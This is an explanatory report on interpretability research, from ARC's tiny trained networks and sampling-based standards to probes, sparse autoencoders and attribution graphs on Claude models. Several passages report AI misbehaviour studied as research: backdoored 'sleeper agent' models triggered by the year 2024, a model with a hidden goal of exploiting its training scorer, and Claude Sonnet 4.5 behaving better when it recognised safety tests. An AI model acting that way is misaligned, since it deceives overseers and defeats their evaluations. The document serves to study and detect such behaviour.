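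A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, provably has no large shortcut, meaning no way to get its results much faster than by running it. Some idealised recurrent networks can simulate such a machine, so they have no large shortcut either. This result does not carry over to trained networks, because it concerns computations of unlimited length. A transformer uses a fixed number of layers for each token, and for any single finite answer, some fast program simply prints it.

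Unstable behaviour is not evidence of irreducibility either. The tent map doubles small errors at every step, but an analyst can find its value after n steps without computing the steps in between, by multiplying the starting number by 2^n and folding the result back into the range from 0 to 1. Even without this shortcut, the analyst could prove useful things about the map, such as that its value never leaves that range.

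Zwirn and Delahaye equate understanding a process with being able to predict or at least anticipate its outcome, so they suggest that nobody could understand an irreducible process. That standard seems too strict. One of their own candidates for irreducibility is the sequence of prime numbers, and a person can fully understand a ten-line program that lists the primes without being able to name the millionth one.

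## How large a network has been fully understood?

The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers could explain only part of the next largest network they studied closely, which has 432 weights. Both belong to AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that ARC published in January 2026. Other researchers have offered detailed accounts of networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, so the answer depends on what counts as full understanding. ARC's definition is demanding but precise enough that people can tell when an explanation falls short.

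### Two standards for an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a way of estimating how well the network performs. The estimate must be mechanistic, meaning that the analyst deduces it from the weights without relying on sample runs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the underlying rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the analyst must derive the correlation from the weights before relying on it. Winer, who works at ARC, admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

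A mechanistic estimate can still be bad. A network that chooses among ten positions would be right 10% of the time if it chose at random, so anyone can estimate its accuracy as 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

For practical purposes, it compares them with sampling. If a network is right with probability p, testing it on N random inputs estimates p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time. Testing it on 10,000 inputs takes about 29 million multiplications and gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate meets the standard if it is as accurate for the same amount of computing. The 10% guess has a squared error of 0.73, which is worse than the average of 0.04 from testing a single random input.

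An analyst could also get lucky or write down 95.3%. To rule this out, ARC proposes adding enough random noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions.

ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it receives suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) illustrate how bold the idea is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. If the principle holds, someone who knew how two chess networks were trained could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play.

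ARC tests for full understanding with surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit, and an outcome with a probability of 1/1,024 carries ten. The total for an explanation is the surprise of the facts that the analyst had to check plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once those facts are known. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights.

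The idea is that training makes the weights unusual only to a limited extent, so a full explanation shouldn't need more coincidences than training produced. A list of correct answers to 1,000 random pairs would be a poor explanation of a two-number network. Each answer had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, so the list could take 1,000 bits, while ten weights stored at 32 bits each contain only 320.

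### Ten weights and 40 bits

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail is the trained two-neuron network that inspired the hand-built one. Its researchers first rescaled the hidden neurons so that the input weights became +1 and −1. They then looked at the second output minus the first. The possible pairs of inputs fall into six regions, and within each region this difference is

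a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1

where a_0 and a_1 are positive numbers that depend on the region. The network is right if the difference is positive when x_0 is larger and negative when x_1 is larger.

In four of the regions, an analyst only needs to know which of a_0 and a_1 is bigger. For example, if both inputs are positive and x_1 is well above x_0, then a_1 > a_0 guarantees a negative difference. In the other two regions, which contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers, the network is right on every pair only if a_0 and a_1 are exactly equal. In the trained network, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

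That mismatch explains the error rate. On a graph of x_1 against x_0, the network should change its answer along the line x_0 = x_1. It instead changes along a line tilted from that one by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and it gets the pairs between the two lines wrong. These pairs form two thin wedges, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, with a combined angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws its inputs from a bell curve, which makes every direction on the graph equally likely. The error rate is therefore 1/2,048 divided by the full circle of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

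| What the researchers checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a_0 and a_1 is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That a_0 and a_1 agree to 1 part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 bits |

Each yes-or-no check adds one bit. Two numbers have very roughly a 1 in 2,048 chance of agreeing that closely by accident, which adds 11 bits for each region. Almost no surprise remains about the accuracy, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to bring a_0 and a_1 close together. ARC did not measure that amount, so this is a judgement.

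ARC describes this analysis as fairly "brute force" because it goes through the regions one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the same approach would need more bits for a much deeper network than that network's weights contain.

The next network has 32 weights and four hidden neurons, takes in three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar cases together, which reduced the number of checks. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that roughly match the result from sampling, and they built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. They are less sure that this analysis counts as full understanding, which is why they say "more-or-less".

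### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-weight network takes in ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons. It has too many regions to check one by one, so ARC's researchers looked for groups of neurons that work almost independently of the rest. They found that neurons 2 and 4 (counting from 0) keep track of the largest number so far. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, the two neurons follow these rules, where x is the newest input and the values on the right come from the previous step:

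new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Suppose the first four inputs are 3, 1, 5 and 2.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 stores the old maximum, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the newest input exceeds it, if any. Their sum is therefore the new maximum. This works for a sequence of any length, but the maximum starts at 0, so the pair ignores negative numbers.

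Neurons 6 and 7 use these values. Neuron 7 computes how far the newest input falls below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous input out of the maximum. When the 2 arrives in the example, neuron 7 equals 5 − 2 = 3 and neuron 6 equals 3 − 2 = 1. They differ because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum, so the 5 was the largest number. The maximum without it, 3, is the second-largest. The network still has to compute the position of the 3. Neuron 1 computes another maximum of this kind, leaving out the input from two steps before the newest.

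ARC's researchers extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons, which computes all ten "leave-one-out" maximums and is right 99% of the time. But it does not explain the trained network, because they could not match most of that network's neurons to hand-built ones. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so there is no obvious small group to study next.

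Rounding the weights also introduces errors. If the two weights of +1 that feed neuron 2 were really 0.98, a maximum set by the first input would shrink to 83% of its value after nine more steps. ARC did not work out how such errors affect the final answer, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. So understanding the five readable neurons does not give an estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says that an estimate matching sampling would be a major research breakthrough for this network and for most of the larger ones in AlgZoo.

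Søgaard hypothesized that no small network is inscrutable. This network is the best counterexample so far, although the only evidence is that a few skilled people have tried to explain it and have not finished.

### Replies to the challenge

ARC challenged others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Martin Keane, who replied online, found that the network was right every time when all the inputs except the largest two were set to zero. Ablating almost any neuron made the network much less accurate, so it seems to need all 16.

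Keane also found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the sequence goes on, and that the output weights turn the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. Once the analyst knows which neurons are on at each step, all the steps combine into one linear formula. Each pair of positions has its own formula, for a total of 90.

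This goes well beyond five neurons, but Keane called an early version lengthy and said it involved "a fair amount of hand waving". The formulas cover only sequences with two nonzero numbers. The network makes no mistakes on those, so all of its mistakes must come from the effect of the other eight numbers, which an estimate of 95.3% has to account for and the formulas leave out.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a method that meets the challenge, with or without the help of AI agents.

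### The clock and the pizza

Researchers seemed to have already explained some much larger networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues explained how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it finds the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. That transformer has about 226,000 weights, more than 500 times as many as the network ARC could not explain.

The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock, which is addition modulo 12. It represents each number as an angle. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or two o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the score is highest when the two angles match.

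With 113 positions on the dial, neighbouring answers are only 3.2 degrees apart, so a neighbouring answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The network separates them more clearly by using several dials whose hands turn at different speeds. When a hand turns 35 times as fast, a neighbouring answer is 112 degrees away and scores −0.37. Nanda and colleagues found five such speeds in their main example. Removing any of them hurt the network's performance, while removing the other speeds did not.

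Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks with slightly different designs can learn another method for the same task, which they called the pizza algorithm. It averages the positions of the two hands instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies towards 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 14, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the line identifies the answer. If the hands point in opposite directions, the midpoint is at the centre, which is on every line, so the network needs another dial.

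The clock and pizza accounts describe different networks, so the pizza account does not refute the clock account. But it shows that an explanation of one trained network may not apply to another that learned the same task. Both accounts also described what the ReLU layer achieved without deriving it from the individual neurons. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues partly derived it for pizza networks, finding that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle.

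The disagreement was sharper for networks that learn to combine shuffles, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that these networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock algorithm adds angles. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and concluded that they sort shuffles into overlapping families and use them to identify the answer. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on trained networks.

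### Turning an explanation into a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed comparing such accounts by using each one to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running a small network on every input also proves this, but it takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which inputs the network handles in the same way. The quality of an explanation then depends on how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

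"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested whether an explanation of how a network works can be used to prove a minimum accuracy for it, using 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the network gave stronger guarantees.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross then applied the test to the networks that combine shuffles of five objects. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone, so those accounts had left out something the networks depended on. Using their own account, which draws on both, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks they trained, with a proof about three times faster than checking every pair.

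A proof can also fail for a reason that has little to do with understanding. Trained weights contain many small irregularities, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the same wrong direction. A hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, but if their signs were independent and random, they would mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1. ARC's estimates can use the smaller figure because they do not have to be guarantees. Winer says many of ARC's methods add up terms that the analyst has no reason to think are correlated.

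### Estimates for random networks

ARC has since made more progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a method for feedforward networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. From a particular network's weights, the method estimates the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any of them.

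A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its weights are 3 and −1 and its two inputs follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with variance 3² + 1² = 10 and standard deviation 3.16. The average of ReLU over a bell curve centred on 0 is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which here is 1.26. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 21,000 inputs for a typical error of 1%.

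The next layer is harder because activations after ReLU are never negative, so they don't follow a bell curve. But each neuron in that layer adds up many of them, and these sums are close to a bell curve when the layer is wide. Wu and colleagues describe the activations using cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the averages. The second-order cumulants measure how much the activations vary and how they vary together, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method, called cumulant propagation, updates these numbers layer by layer until it reaches the output. Tracking higher orders gives a more accurate answer in a wide network but takes more computation.

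For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the method is provably faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 times for four, with some results above 100. With eight layers, it was less efficient than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

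These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the program often takes longer to run than sampling, because its developers made no serious attempt to speed it up on real hardware.

The advantage is greater for rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many runs would usually produce no such event. ARC is interested in the method mainly because a dangerous behaviour might be too rare to appear in tests.

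### Depth, narrow layers and training

Depth is a problem because each layer's approximation adds to the errors of earlier layers. ARC launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to encourage better methods, and it encouraged contestants to use language models. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

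*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, concludes that cumulant propagation could not compete at that depth. A version based on averages and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The benefit of the third-order version fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32 layers, where its results were unstable. The survey was compiled with help from a language model. It may not reflect the best methods available because it leaves out the leading entries, whose makers had published nothing.

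For Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give cumulant methods a better chance. *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that was around tenth place at the time.

Narrow networks are difficult for a different reason. When a neuron adds up only a few activations, the sum can be far from a bell curve, and tracking higher orders can make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on a narrow random network as the required error shrinks.

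Training is the biggest obstacle. In a wide random network, the high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make some of them important, and there are far too many to track. ARC hopes to record which ones matter as training proceeds and give this information to the estimator as advice, but it has not yet shown that this works. The results for random networks are therefore weak evidence about the 432-weight network, which is narrow, recurrent and trained.

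### Is ARC's standard too strict?

People often understand how something works without being able to calculate how well it performs. A mechanic can explain an engine without deriving its failure rate from the shape of its parts. Similarly, someone who knows that neurons 2 and 4 store a running maximum understands part of how the network works, even if they can't predict its accuracy from that.

Sampling is also very hard to beat on tiny networks. A computer can run the 432-weight network 10,000 times in a fraction of a second, so a correct and informative explanation could still do worse than sampling. Failing ARC's test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is wrong.

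The standard can also be too lenient. Cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks, but its output doesn't show what any neuron does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts the goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most other researchers want. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

The best argument for the standard is that it exposes gaps a plausible explanation can hide. Someone could correctly describe the ten-weight network as subtracting one number from the other and never notice that it fails on one pair in 13,000. The accounts of the shuffle networks also looked convincing until researchers tried to prove something with them. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction by a writer outside ARC, values the approach because, unlike phrases such as "human-understandable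 explanations", it gives the field a clear goal.

If explaining a network's main algorithm counts as fully understanding it, the record rises from 32 weights to perhaps 226,000. The 432-weight network still would not qualify, because most of its neurons have no agreed explanation. The difference probably depends more on the tasks than on the number of weights. Addition modulo 113 has a neat mathematical structure, and the network that learned it had ample capacity, so most of what its weights do can be described as rotations at five frequencies. ARC's hand-built method for ten numbers needs 22 hidden neurons, but the 432-weight network has only 16, so it must be using a more compressed method that nobody has yet fully described.

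## How much of a large language model can current tools explain?

Nobody has explained a whole language model the way ARC's researchers explained their smallest networks. Current tools can show that a model represents a particular piece of information, and they can sometimes trace several of the steps that led to a particular word. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers judged that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model did.

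### Probes

Probes, like the ones that predicted the Sokoban network's moves, are simple models that read a property from a network's activations. To train one, researchers run the network on labelled examples, such as true and false sentences, record the activations at one layer and fit a weight to each neuron. For the pair of neurons that store A − B and A + B, a probe for A would give each a weight of ½, because half their sum is A, even though neither neuron represents A by itself.

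Probes take little compute, but they find only the properties that someone thought to label. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes a similar point about maps of a transformer's attention, which show where information may flow but not what that information is or whether the output depends on it.

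A complex probe may even learn to compute a property from loosely related clues. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it gets 90% right with real labels and 85% with random ones, its high score is poor evidence that the network represents the property. Researchers can also test whether the network uses the information by removing the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. If the network's behaviour changes, the information probably mattered, but the network may use the information even if nothing changes, because it may have a second copy.

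A probe can be enough to detect a known problem. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. They compared a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as the probe's direction. According to Barez and colleagues, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher on this probe than a randomly chosen normal prompt more than 99% of the time.

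The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. But the planted behaviour changed the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it, and a problem that arises by accident might be harder to detect. The probe also does not show how the trigger causes the behaviour.

### Turning activations into words

Other methods translate activations into words, so researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. A transformer's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix to score every possible token. The logit lens applies this matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions tend to be vague in early layers and narrow to the answer in later ones.

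The logit lens is limited because middle layers may arrange information differently from the last layer. Researchers have developed several alternatives, but Barez and colleagues describe problems with each.

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | Train a correction for each layer before applying the final matrix | It tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer |
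| Jacobian lens | Measure how small changes in a layer affect later outputs, averaged over many prompts, and use this to translate activations into tokens | It shows single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several |
| Patchscopes | Copy an activation into another prompt and let the model continue the text | The copied activation may be unlike anything the model normally processes there |
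| Trained verbalisers | Train a language model to answer questions about activations | It may work out the original prompt and answer from that |

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026. It has helped researchers study multi-step reasoning, and they can use its directions to push a model's output towards or away from a concept. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it works best between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

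The problem with verbalisers is harder to notice because their answers are fluent. Suppose a prompt mentions the capital of France and a verbaliser reports that the model is representing Paris. The report could be a correct reading of the activations, or a guess that anyone would make after reading the prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to find a model's features without labels. Its first half turns recorded activations into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. In the standard version, training minimises

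‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)

Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, and z_1 to z_n are the feature strengths, which cannot be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ, which researchers choose.

The example of three features stored in two neurons, along directions 120 degrees apart, shows why the penalty is necessary. When A and B are both active at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 2, 2 and 1 for A, B and C give the same activations, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Neither description has any reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for the correct one and 5λ for the other.

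The preference for few features can also give the wrong answer. When all three features are equally active, they cancel out, so the best-scoring description is that none is active. The penalty also distorts strengths, so with λ = 0.1, a lone feature whose true strength is 1 scores best when its strength is estimated as 0.95. Some newer versions avoid this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, commonly between 32 and 150.

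The features that a trained autoencoder finds are directions with no labels. Researchers, or language models they use, read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a label for it. Some features never activate, and these can make up 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder.

Autoencoders' reconstructions of a language model's activations leave out a substantial part of the original. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When it replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

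These measurements show how well an autoencoder copies activations, but not whether its features are useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticises most studies for relying on such proxies instead of testing the method on a practical task. Practical tests have often produced disappointing results.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported one such test in 2025. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. In an earlier progress update, it had listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

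*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of classification tasks. Autoencoders did better than simple methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simple methods brought no consistent gain. Simple methods also gave results similar to those of autoencoders in finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

Most of these tests favour probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that nobody has thought to label, and the results don't rule out that use. They do show that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee practical value. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the features are meaningful at all.

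### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point but not how the model calculated them. Researchers train a similar auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to imitate the calculation in an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a module that transforms information at each position of a transformer. The transcoder receives the same input as the MLP and predicts its output, using only a few active features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

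Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt led to one token of the output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and its attention patterns, which set how much information each position takes from every other position.
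2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and hold the attention patterns fixed.
3. Add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, so that the final output matches exactly.
4. Calculate each feature's contribution to every later feature by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contribute 0.6.
5. Remove the features and links that matter least to the output.

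Before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand and test the result by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is one of the clearest cases, because researchers can run a model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see which pairs activate each feature. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "36+59=" and found two main paths that run in parallel.

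One path computes the last digit. Some features respond to a first number ending in 6 and others to a second number ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other path estimates the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate one for "the sum is about 92". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and features for 95 produce the answer.

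The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a feature only adds up its inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair with a sum of 5, and write f(a, b) for its total, measured from the threshold, when the numbers are a and b. Each number contributes separately, so

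f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also responds wrongly to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

The researchers tested the account by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The size was still about right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had counted the 9 twice. By that logic, doing the same to the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and the account doesn't explain why.

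Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that contains no sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph shows nothing like that.

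This does explain how the model gets from the two numbers to 95, but the explanation has several gaps besides the answer of 91. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model brings the two numbers together at the equals sign. It also doesn't explain how a citation triggers addition. The simplified diagram leaves out features that the model needs but that seemed too obvious to discuss, such as those marking the prompt as a maths problem.

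Labelling features was difficult even for addition. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They found these errors only by checking the features against the full set of 10,000 sums. Researchers can't do the same for a feature connected with, say, refusing a request, because they can't list every possible input.

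### What "a quarter of prompts" means

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that a graph taught them something satisfying about a quarter of the time. This doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model, and they stress that the cases they published are successes. In one case, the model had to write the second line of a poem to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the line began and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

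Other measurements give a better idea of how much the transcoders miss.

| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (0% would be a perfect copy) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small model's MLPs with transcoder features and used no error nodes. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, where many words are easy to predict.

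Error nodes also show how much of a particular answer is unexplained. In one example graph for the small model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and 39% started at error nodes. Pruning a graph leaves more unexplained. For one acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to its important nodes, while a more readable version with 55 nodes accounted for 70%.

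Some graphs explain almost nothing. When the researchers asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph linked the answer to a feature that responds to text after "(b)". It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened through the attention patterns. Another prompt disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

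### What developers use the tools for

Interpretability tools are most useful when a partial answer is enough. A probe can flag suspicious activations for a person to check, and researchers can use a graph to come up with an explanation, which they then test by experiment. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that had been given a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Features representing those flaws were active in every conversation the researchers looked at, including ones where the flaws had no bearing on the answer.

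Developers have used such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognised safety tests as tests. They found directions in its activations linked to this recognition and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that its good results depended partly on recognising the test, something its outputs alone could not have shown.

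A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing should only slightly reduce concern that a model is dangerous.

### Which limits would more computing power remove?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, found that most research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models, and that researchers still disagree about how much these methods contribute to safety. They regard these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. More computing power would help with some of these limits more than with others.

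Cost is the easiest limit to reduce. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published *Gemma Scope*, a free set of sparse autoencoders, because few researchers outside industry could afford to train their own. Cross-layer transcoders are more expensive, and training one for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on a specialised chip. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public software for attribution graphs that supports open models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 700 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

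Interpreting the graphs also takes a lot of human time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually understands the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. At one hour per graph, one person would need about five years of full-time work to explain a 10,000-token answer token by token.

More computing power would also help with rare features, though slowly. Training adds a feature to the dictionary if the feature reduces the average error. If two features reduce the error equally when active, but one is active on one token in a thousand and the other on one in a billion, the common feature reduces the average error a million times as much. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them among the 34 million features in its dictionary. Features for rare and dangerous behaviour could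 be missing for the same reason.

Other gaps need new methods. Attribution graphs don't explain attention patterns, however large the transcoder is. They also show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being off. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. Finding them required comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin". Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 also complicate analysis because editing an activation in one layer can change which experts run in later layers.

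A larger dictionary can make some problems worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word appears. The features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. Someone who wants to know how the model chooses "during" then has to group the related features by hand.

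Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could work differently from the model, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different calculations. When the researchers changed a feature and compared the effects in the transcoder and the model, the results were similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test.

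Even a complete graph that was accurate in every detail could be inscrutable to a person. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity their most consistent finding, and suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model faithfully. Some of the graph's features might also not match any human concept.

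## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is correct?

Researchers who explain part of a language model have no known correct answer to check their explanation against, but they can test a method of analysis on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. An exact simulation let them record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors while the chip started up one of three video games.

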